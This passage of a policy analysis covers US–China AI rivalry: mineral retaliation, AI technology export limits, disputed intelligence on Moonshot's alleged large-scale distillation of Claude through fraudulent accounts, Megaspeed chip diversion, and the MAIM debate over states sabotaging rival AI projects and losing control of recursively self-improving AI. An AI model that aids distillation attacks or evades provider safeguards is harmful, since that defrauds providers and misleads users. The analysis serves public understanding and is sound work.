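China's restrictions on minerals are the clearest case of retaliation, though not all of them were a response to chip controls. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced its controls on memory and chipmaking machines, China banned exports to the United States of antimony and of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, but that came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which are the more likely cause.

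China imposed its widest restrictions in October 2025. They covered rare earths and the equipment to process them, artificial diamonds, lithium batteries and graphite, and required foreign buyers to tell the Chinese government in detail how they would use the goods. China also claimed authority over some products made abroad and extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. The rules clearly resembled American ones, and BIS had adopted the same ownership threshold ten days earlier. Ten days is a short time to draft such an elaborate system, so Chinese officials had probably prepared it in advance and were waiting for an occasion to use it. Upcoming talks with the United States also gave Beijing a reason to acquire something to trade.

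China's retaliation worked, at least for a time. Exports of rare-earth magnets slowed sharply or stopped, and Washington suspended its ownership rule as part of the trade truce. Buyers in Japan, South Korea and Europe suffered too, although their governments had not written the rule. The American controls thus exposed allies to costs that no estimate of Nvidia's losses includes.

### Keeping Chinese AI at home

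Beijing already had the legal tools it used to order Meta to undo its purchase of Manus and, in October 2026, to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. It added the 23, which include some designs for AI and memory chips, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. In August 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, Beijing had added the technology behind personalised recommendations to the same catalogue. That was more than two years before the first AI chip controls.

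China probably adopted these measures more because its AI succeeded than because of the chip controls. A country has little reason to restrict exports of technology that nobody abroad wants, and by 2026 American companies wanted Chinese models and the people who made them. The controls may have contributed indirectly, since American limits on chips and investment give founders a reason to move their companies out of China. And once the US government treats models and agents as strategic goods, Chinese officials can cite its example when they do the same.

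### The complaint to the World Trade Organization

China responded to the first broad US controls by asking the World Trade Organization (WTO) for consultations with the United States on 12 December 2022, two months after the controls were introduced. China argues that the controls break trade rules and that Washington misuses the idea of national security. The United States replies that security decisions are not a matter for the WTO. Article XXI of the main trade treaty lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations.

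WTO panels have not accepted that a government can simply declare that the exception applies. Three days before China's request, a panel ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium that Washington had defended on the same grounds. But a favourable ruling would do China little good, because the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body has not had enough judges to hear a case since December 2019 because Washington blocks their appointment. China has changed American policy faster by requiring licences for rare-earth exports than it could have through the WTO.

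## What happens when the intelligence behind a measure is disputed?

Before officials blacklist a Chinese company or tighten a chip rule, they usually have to explain what the company did. Much of what they know comes from secret sources or from American companies with an interest in the outcome, and the accused company nearly always denies the claim or stays silent. An official statement about a rival's capability or conduct is a contested intelligence claim when its evidence is secret, incomplete or disputed. In 2026 the Trump administration accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot without publishing its evidence. It also faced questions in Congress about whether it had done too little with evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company.

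### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Customs records are among the easiest evidence to get, because governments routinely publish trade statistics. Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can expose gaps. For example, China recorded receiving many more servers from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending. But smugglers mislabel goods, the customs category for servers covers ordinary office machines as well as those full of restricted GPUs, and rented compute never appears in the records.

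Chipmakers' order books are more precise. Nvidia knows what it sold to each direct customer, but many of its chips pass through server makers and distributors, and the company may not know who ends up with them. Investigators sometimes track shipments themselves. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be headed to China. A tracker can show where one shipment went, but not how many others took the same route.

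Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, from which analysts estimate how much electricity it could use. If H100 chips need about 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of cooling and networking, a 140-megawatt site could run 100,000 of them. If the site held B200s that need about 2 kilowatts each, it could run only 70,000, but they would have the processing power of about 160,000 H100s. The site would look much the same from space in either case. It could also be half empty, and photographs can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or recommending videos.

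Published models offer a different kind of check. Training a model takes roughly this many operations:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and the company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It also reported using 2.79 million H800 chip-hours. If both figures are right, each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of its theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers. That is a normal rate, so the account is plausible.

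DeepSeek's training run cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, a figure that alarmed American investors in January 2025. DeepSeek said this left out earlier research and experiments. Three US agencies argued in September 2026 that it also left out the cost of data DeepSeek obtained by distilling other companies' models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Only the developer knows for certain what data it used to train a model, even if the model is published and anyone can count its parameters.

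AI companies can watch what customers do with their models, and sometimes learn a surprising amount about those customers' own work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Alibaba's staff used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to help build their own training systems, and how the Chinese company SenseTime used it to write the software for its distillation programme. But customers who connect through resellers can look like ordinary subscribers in Singapore or Japan, and Anthropic cannot see what they do with the answers afterwards.

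People inside a programme can explain its purpose, unlike photographs or trade records, but they can also lie. An employee's letter exposed Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union, but much of the false case about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003 came from a single defector.

### Why AI is hard to verify

In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask when rivals can check each other's compliance with limits on a technology. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but no government will let them see so much that they learn its other secrets. Whether inspectors can detect cheating without learning those secrets depends on what Vaynman and Volpe call the technology's distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use) and its integration (how widely the technology is used in a country's armed forces and economy).

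Inspectors have to examine a technology more closely when its military and civilian uses look alike, and close inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. When both are true, any inspection thorough enough to be useful reveals too much to be acceptable. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control. They compared modern weapons technologies and found the pattern they expected.

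Uranium enrichment falls outside the dead zone because an inspector can visit an enrichment plant without learning much about the country's banks or air defences. AI is harder to inspect, as Vaynman and Volpe argued in their 2025 chapter. An inspector at one of Alibaba's data centres might have to read customers' files to find out whether any customer worked for the army.

Their theory is about agreements, but it also helps explain accusations. China has no reason to let American officials search Alibaba's servers, so Washington has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and company records, which it is reluctant to publish. An inspector can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia by finding it and reading its serial number, without knowing what it is calculating. It is harder to prove that one model learned from another, and harder still to prove that a company knowingly helps an army.

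### The accusation against Moonshot

Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot five months before the White House named the company in connection with Kimi K3. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published in February, alleged that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made similar complaints about Chinese companies.

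On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in a White House memo that the government had "information indicating" deliberate, industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China, according to PC Gamer. PC Gamer also reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios's description of campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", which resembles what Anthropic had reported in February. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) pointed out that the memo came shortly before Trump was due to visit Beijing.

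The White House promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that this would frighten Chinese developers, and Anthropic's later figures show no sign that it did.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. On 22 July Kratsios posted on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he was considering imposing sanctions on the company and adding it to a trade blacklist.

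Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's output, as Chow noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the comments "entirely unfounded". Sarah Heck, a public policy executive at Anthropic, responded that Chinese theft of US models created serious risks to national security. Her response was sympathetic to Kratsios but did not confirm that Moonshot had copied Fable.

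### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

Many AI researchers objected to the accusation. Some called it "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds a copyright on a model's output, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). Randy Xian, who works for Moonshot, joked that his company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's on 15 July.

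| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and the US government soon orders it to suspend foreigners' access |
| 1 July | Fable becomes public, by Xian's account |
| 15–17 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 (reports give different days) |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| 8 September | Three US agencies publish an advisory on Chinese distillation |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes figures for Moonshot's use of Claude from May to July |

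The 1 July date that Xian gives is probably when Fable returned after its suspension. Reuters reported that Fable was withdrawn about a month before K3's launch, so Moonshot could also have accessed it through resellers for a short time in June.

The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a long time to plan and train. But developers often use distilled data near the end of training, to fine-tune a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning takes much less data. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own R1 model.

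Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected the 800,000 examples in three or four days. If K3 uses 100 billion parameters for each token and each example is 5,000 tokens long, fine-tuning would take 2.4 × 10²¹ operations by the formula above. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s could perform these in under two hours. Selecting the examples and testing the result would take longer, but two weeks could be enough.

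Fable could therefore have made a late contribution to K3, but the evidence published since July mostly concerns Anthropic's Opus models, which Anthropic described in September as the target of the distillation campaigns. The only company it named as trying to distil Fable was Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, which gave up on Fable's cyber skills because of the model's safeguards. If Anthropic had found evidence in its logs that Moonshot was copying Fable, it would have had every reason to say so, because this would have vindicated the White House. Moonshot might still have bought transcripts of Fable from resellers without Anthropic noticing, but nobody has shown that it did.

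The broader accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude has much better support. Anthropic reports that over ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges to train its models. The requests went through 5,380 accounts, so each averaged fewer than six a day, which would not look unusual for a single subscriber. Alibaba's activity was more conspicuous. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each.

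The 23 million exchanges cannot all be counted as training data, because some may only have answered customers' questions and part of the period came after K3's launch. In a Taiwanese news report, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, 林 (2026) points out that Anthropic is both the accuser and a competitor, and notes that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The US government repeated the broader accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named Moonshot and five other companies. The Next Web reports that they accused Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025. The advisory is more specific than anything Kratsios had posted, but it may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on the same logs.

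The most interesting support for Anthropic may be an inquiry by the Chinese government, which has no wish to help the company. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether the two companies leaked sensitive user data to Anthropic. Moonshot could have leaked data this way only if it had sent its customers' requests to Claude, yet Chinese diplomats were calling the American claims groundless. The regulator has not published a finding.

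On current evidence, Moonshot probably distilled Claude on a large scale, but the claim that it used Fable to make K3 is unproven. Whether distillation is theft is a separate question. Kratsios accepts that ordinary distillation is useful, but objects to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale. Using false identities to get around a company's terms may be fraud or breach of contract, even if the model's answers aren't protected by copyright.

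### Did Moonshot use banned chips in Thailand?

Later reporting supports Kratsios's claim about the type of chip more than his claim about its location. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware summarises a report in The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwells held by two Chinese companies. Neither company had enough, so Moonshot's engineers had to connect eight-chip servers across data centres.

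Those details do not fit the original accusation very well. Nvidia usually sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips, so the eight-chip servers were probably a different Blackwell product. They also seem to have been in China, since Tom's Hardware writes that Moonshot evaded Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. Smuggling chips into China would be a more serious breach than using them in Thailand. Both accounts could be true, because Kratsios mentioned Moonshot's models in general when he discussed the GB300s, and a company can use several sites.

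Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government have given conflicting accounts of which chips trained Kimi K3, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*. Moonshot reportedly agreed to use 20,000 of Alibaba's older chips, but this does not resolve the dispute because The Next Web found it unclear where those chips were. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with the White House, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026). Huang knows the chip trade very well, but he also had an interest in denying that Nvidia's products had ended up with Moonshot.

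Whether Moonshot bought or rented the servers matters legally. Kratsios used the word "acquired". Selling GB300s to a Chinese company's branch in Thailand required a licence, but renting the branch time on a Thai company's GB300s was still mostly legal in July 2026. In the week of the accusation, a BIS spokesperson told The Information that the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips. An administration official said talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were preliminary.

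The reports make it fairly likely that Moonshot used Blackwells for K3, though they rely on anonymous sources. No public evidence confirms the claim about GB300s in Thailand. It should be easier to settle than the distillation claim, because investigators could look for the servers in a particular building.

### Megaspeed

In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia replied that it had made its own inquiries, including visits to several Megaspeed sites, and found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. It described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud company operating within American rules.

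Press reports in October 2026 alleged that US intelligence agencies had warned about Megaspeed and that the Commerce Department had failed to act. By 12 November, Megaspeed was at the centre of a political scandal involving Jensen Huang and had promised to cooperate with the American authorities, according to AP's *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026).

The most damaging allegation about the inquiry has little public support. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reported that Nvidia's lawyer had called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and that investigators then had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. YAC News is a little-known outlet, and the Commerce Department has not said who gave the order. Even if the report is right, a senior official might have legitimate reasons to supervise contact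 with a major company. The order would be much more serious if it stopped investigators from getting records they needed.

On 16 November the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of an open investigation, which is unusual. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.

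This timeline shows that Commerce acted, but not that it acted quickly. At least four months, and perhaps as many as sixteen, passed between the start of the inquiry and the request for Nvidia's records. The departments also complained of "inaccurate information" in the press without identifying any, and they did not mention warnings from intelligence agencies or a call from Nvidia's lawyer. They did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received by June 2025, or whether it later obtained more from other sellers. Those two questions are important because the larger press estimate is $7.5 billion.

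Some of the silence may be justified. Prosecutors usually keep criminal investigations secret, and blacklisting a company can prompt its associates to destroy documents. The public therefore can't easily tell a careful investigation from a neglected one until prosecutors bring charges.

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months before it publicly defended the company in October 2025. Nvidia may have been sincere, since a careful seller can suspend a customer without proof of wrongdoing. But readers who knew about the suspension would have given less weight to the statement "we found no diversion."

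Several offences are possible, and each would need different evidence. If Megaspeed sent chips to China, a count of serial numbers at its data centres should show that some are missing. If it was really a branch of a Chinese company, Nvidia's sales to it needed licences wherever the chips were, and investigators would have to trace who owned it. If it only rented computing power to Chinese customers, it may have broken no American export rule before November 2026. Counting chips would not test either of the last two possibilities.

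Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations continue. The police finding does not clear Megaspeed in the United States, because American export rules forbid some things that Singaporean law does not.

Some of the organisations that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026 had ties to Megaspeed. Senior Democrats on two House committees asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or passed it to the Justice Department. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that they requested documents by 1 December. The suspicion that Nvidia influenced the inquiry, also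 the subject of Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026), remains unconfirmed. The joint statement did not accuse Nvidia or any Commerce official of wrongdoing.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the H20

Claims that a company helps an army are harder to test than claims about chips. In June 2025 an anonymous senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official pointed to more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers. The official also alleged that the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain chips, but would not say whether DeepSeek had succeeded.

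Procurement records are good evidence because anyone can look them up. Reuters later found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. They show that military buyers wanted DeepSeek's models, which is a reason to worry about what those models can do. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an army can use them without the company's help or knowledge. The tenders therefore don't show that DeepSeek was willing to help the military. Its willingness was the more serious part of the accusation, and the official offered no public evidence for it.

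The same official claimed that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, which US rules did not allow it to buy. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used legally bought H800s. In February 2026 another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that these were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how DeepSeek had got them.

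In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the Chinese military technical support for operations against targets in the United States. The memo drew on declassified intelligence, but the newspaper could not verify the claims. Alibaba called them false and suggested that whoever leaked the memo wanted to damage Trump's recent trade truce with China.

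BIS later approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to Alibaba, a decision that is hard to reconcile with the memo. Officials may have thought the intelligence was weak, accepted it but decided the sales were worth the risk, or believed that licence conditions would keep the chips away from the army. Each position is defensible, but the government has not explained which one it holds, so outsiders have little idea how seriously to take the accusation.

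The Chinese government makes disputed claims too. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator suggested the chip might contain hidden functions for tracking its location or shutting it down remotely, but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors or kill switches.

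The regulator's suspicion had some basis. Members of Congress had proposed a law to make exporters add location tracking to advanced chips, and two weeks later Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in server shipments. Neither fact shows that the H20 contained tracking technology. China also had the chip itself, whereas Washington makes most of its own accusations without access to the product. Chinese engineers could have taken the chip apart and published a test for others to repeat. Because they published no such test, it is more likely that Beijing mainly wanted to help Huawei or gain something to bargain with.

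### How secrecy and interests distort the evidence

Governments have good reasons for keeping intelligence secret. If American officials reveal which message led them to a data centre, the people who sent it will change how they communicate. An AI company that explains exactly how it caught a distiller shows others how to avoid detection. But secrecy also lets officials hold back weak evidence, and it keeps people who know the subject better from correcting them. The researchers who objected to Kratsios's post knew a lot about training schedules. Before the government made its accusation, they could have told it which version the dates would support.

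Hedged language tends to disappear as a claim spreads. The September advisory described the distillation as "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies commonly use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and saying that a government knew about something is a much weaker claim than saying that it ordered it. Someone who reads only that "China" is stealing American AI will miss both qualifications.

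Companies now supply much of the evidence, and each has something to gain or lose. Anthropic wants tighter controls and competes with the companies it accuses. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and has repeatedly found little sign that its customers divert them. Both companies' evidence still has value, because Anthropic's figures are specific enough for a Chinese company to challenge with its own records, and Nvidia can send staff to places that BIS would struggle to visit. A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who could have used the Moonshot affair to complain about his own Chinese rivals, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models were distilled from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

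Officials can also choose when to make their claims public. The April memo came before Trump's trip to Beijing, and the September advisory came a few weeks before he was due to meet Xi Jinping again. The accusation against Moonshot came days after a Chinese model embarrassed American companies. This timing doesn't make the claims false, but it makes them easier for the accused to dismiss. China's commerce ministry called the advisory an attempt to suppress competition and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-owned *Global Times*. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and asked for more cooperation on AI, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

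China has given equally little detail in its denials. It could have asked Moonshot to publish its training records, or at least to say whether the company had sent customers' requests to Claude. Both governments have treated the dispute mainly as a contest of reputations.

Politics can also lead officials to play down a threat. An administration that has sold chips to China for a share of the revenue has a reason to avoid drawing attention to where other chips have gone. No public evidence shows that this affected the Megaspeed inquiry, but the suspicion arises because the same department promotes exports, collects the revenue and investigates the exporters. Critics may find this harder to challenge than Iraq-style exaggeration, which involves a public claim they can examine, because the public may never hear of a warning that officials ignore.

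### Acting on a false claim or waiting on a true one

A government with disputed evidence can often wait and check. Whether it should depends on what the delay would cost if the claim is true, as well as on the confidence threshold for acting at all. Let F be the harm from acting at once on a claim that turns out to be false, and T the extra harm from waiting on a claim that turns out to be true. If q is the chance that the claim is true, it makes sense to act at once when

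q × T > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + T)

If F is 10 and T is 2, the government should be at least 83 per cent sure before it acts without checking. If F is 2 and T is 10, it needs to be only 17 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but the Moonshot and Megaspeed cases differ in roughly this way.

Blacklisting Moonshot over Fable in July would have done little to reduce the damage from the alleged distillation. Moonshot was publishing K3's weights, so no American order could withdraw the model, and Anthropic could close suspicious accounts without waiting for the government. If the claim was false, the United States would have punished Moonshot for something it had not done and invited Chinese retaliation. American businesses that used K3 might also have suffered. Waiting carried some risk, since Moonshot was reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips to train its next model,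 but BIS could address that by refusing licences and investigating sellers.

If the suspicion about Megaspeed was right, every month of sales could put thousands more chips within reach of Chinese companies, and officials would struggle to get them back. A temporary halt would have delayed some of Nvidia's sales and lost Megaspeed some business, but both companies could have resumed trading if the inquiry had cleared Megaspeed. So Commerce had good reason to stop the shipments early, on evidence far too weak to convict anyone.

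The administration spoke out against Moonshot within about a week of K3's launch but took at least four months to ask Nvidia for Megaspeed's records. An accusation is less severe than a sanction, and officials treated the July talks about the Entity List as preliminary. But a public accusation can still do harm. If it proves wrong, allies and companies will be slower to believe the next one, as Washington learned after Iraq. Bessent's threat of sanctions could also have frightened off Moonshot's customers and investors before anybody had tested the evidence.

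False suspicion can hurt ordinary customers as well. The September advisory recommends that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that an innocent customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A company that uses Claude to check medical software might act on the altered answers. Blocking the account or asking the user for identification would do less harm because the customer could complain.

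### What could governments publish?

Governments have sometimes published secret evidence when they needed others to believe them. In October 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council its spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs revealed something about American cameras, but they ended the argument over whether the missiles existed. Governments could also disclose evidence in disputes over chips. In the case of the GB300s in Thailand, officials could name the data centre and the seller and give the serial numbers of some of the servers. Nvidia could check the numbers against its sales records, and the Thai government could send someone to look. Officials would not need to reveal who first told Washington about the servers.

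In the Megaspeed case, the Justice and Commerce departments could publish the number of chips that Nvidia sold to the company and the number that inspectors found in June 2025. A gap would suggest diversion. If the numbers matched, attention could move to who owned Megaspeed and who rented its chips. Publication may have to wait until prosecutors have decided on charges. Indictments also give the public specific claims, because prosecutors have to state dates, amounts and names that a defendant can challenge in court. The public can already learn more about how smuggling works from the charges over Supermicro's servers than from any official's post on X.

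Anthropic could let independent researchers check its distillation claim by examining a sample of the exchanges, with customers' details removed, and the records that link the accounts to Moonshot. Because K3's weights are open, researchers could also measure the probability it assigns to passages that Fable wrote, and compare that with the probability it assigns to similar passages by models that Moonshot could not have seen. If K3 assigned unusually high probability to Fable's wording across thousands of private exchanges, it was probably trained on text like it. The test would be weaker with public examples, because K3's training data could have included them from the internet. For the same reason, a Chinese model occasionally identifying itself as Claude is weak evidence of distillation.

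Open weights also help to settle how good K3 is without Claude. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot's website sometimes passes requests to Claude. If so, anyone who tests Kimi there may be testing an American model. Researchers who run the published weights on their own computers avoid that problem.

Some evidence will have to stay secret, but a government can still say how confident it is, whether any of its agencies disagree, and whether its information comes from a company with an interest in the result. Congress's intelligence committees and allied governments can review the secret evidence in private. The allies have their own sources and less reason to accept Washington's conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests Chinese models jointly with its American counterpart. Asking the same testers to check a distillation claim before an official posts it would be a small addition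 to that work.

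## Would a state sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects, and what are the alternatives?

Export controls leave a rival's laboratories running, but some strategists expect governments to sabotage AI projects if superintelligence looks close. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for this view in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

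### How MAIM is supposed to work

The argument starts from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion. A country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, because the country could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the resulting AI, and the AI could endanger them too if it lost control.

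*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that the rival could probably also disrupt the project. Frontier training depends on data centres too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A state can escalate against a rival's AI project in stages. It begins with espionage, to learn what the rival is building. It can then covertly sabotage the project so that training fails or produces a disappointing model. If that isn't enough, it can launch open cyberattacks and then physically attack data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. The last stage is a wider conflict, with threats against targets unrelated to AI. If each government knows that the other can escalate in this way, neither should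 try for a monopoly on advanced AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe this stand-off as the default situation between states and recommend ways to preserve it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the description with the recommendations. The difference matters because some of the recommendations are unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss which projects they would sabotage, to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid hardening AI projects so heavily that a rival could no longer stop them. Someone could agree that China might sabotage an American project and still think it foolish to leave the project open to sabotage.

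### When would a government act?

A government that relies on nuclear deterrence can watch for something as obvious as a missile launch, but an AI project advances through many small steps, none of which looks like an attack. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this objection the same month the MAIM paper came out. Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they feared each side would study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

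In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. American officials might sabotage a Chinese stockpile of chips meant for an ordinary cloud service. Or they might watch the chips so closely that they miss a new kind of model. Each government would also know that the other might strike on a false alarm, which would give both a reason to strike first.

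False alarms are a bigger problem when real threats are rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 large AI projects are attempts at a recursion, and that a spy agency flags 90 per cent of those attempts and 5 per cent of ordinary projects. It would flag 18 real attempts and 49 ordinary projects, so only 27 per cent of its alarms would be right. If the agency ran a second, equally accurate check on the flagged projects, 87 per cent of those flagged twice would be real attempts. But this works only if the two checks make independent errors. Two checks that both relied on counting chips would tend to make the same mistakes.

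Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is itself a usable red line, and that governments can deter each other without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Mild sabotage could also warn a rival that it had gone too far. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most forecasts it would take months or years, long enough for talks and further checks.

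One weakness in their comparison with critical infrastructure is that a rival could start a recursion without outsiders noticing, whereas everyone notices when the electricity fails. Companies already use AI in their own research, so "fully autonomous" research would be the end of a gradual change, and the data centre might look the same from outside throughout. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but regard it as a problem for any race to superintelligence. They propose inspections and other ways to verify what a data centre is doing. If those methods worked, governments would need to guess much less, but they might also be able to enforce an ordinary agreement.

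### Would sabotage stop or deter a project?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence dependable, including clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation. They judge that MAIM fails four of them and may fail the other three. A country could rebuild a data centre, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous, also questions whether sabotage could reliably stop progress.

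Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with nuclear retaliation unhelpful, because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. They instead compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That campaign interrupted Iran's enrichment, but inspectors lost track of the uranium. Unlike China and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

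Sabotage that works may still fail to deter, as Rehman and his colleagues pointed out. A government that gives up its project loses the project, and a government whose rival wrecks the project loses the same thing. It might as well try. A small calculation shows what the threat would have to add. Let V be what a state gains if its project succeeds, H the extra harm it suffers if a rival sabotages the project, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. Compared with stopping voluntarily, racing is worthwhile when

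(1 − s) × V > s × H, or equivalently s < V / (V + H)

If H is zero, the state races unless sabotage is certain to work. If V is 100 and H is 50, a chance of successful sabotage above 67 per cent deters it. The state would then not start a project at a single site that an attacker had an 80 per cent chance of stopping. If the project could continue from any one of three such sites, and the attacks succeeded or failed independently, the attacker's chance of stopping it would fall to 51 per cent, and the state would race.

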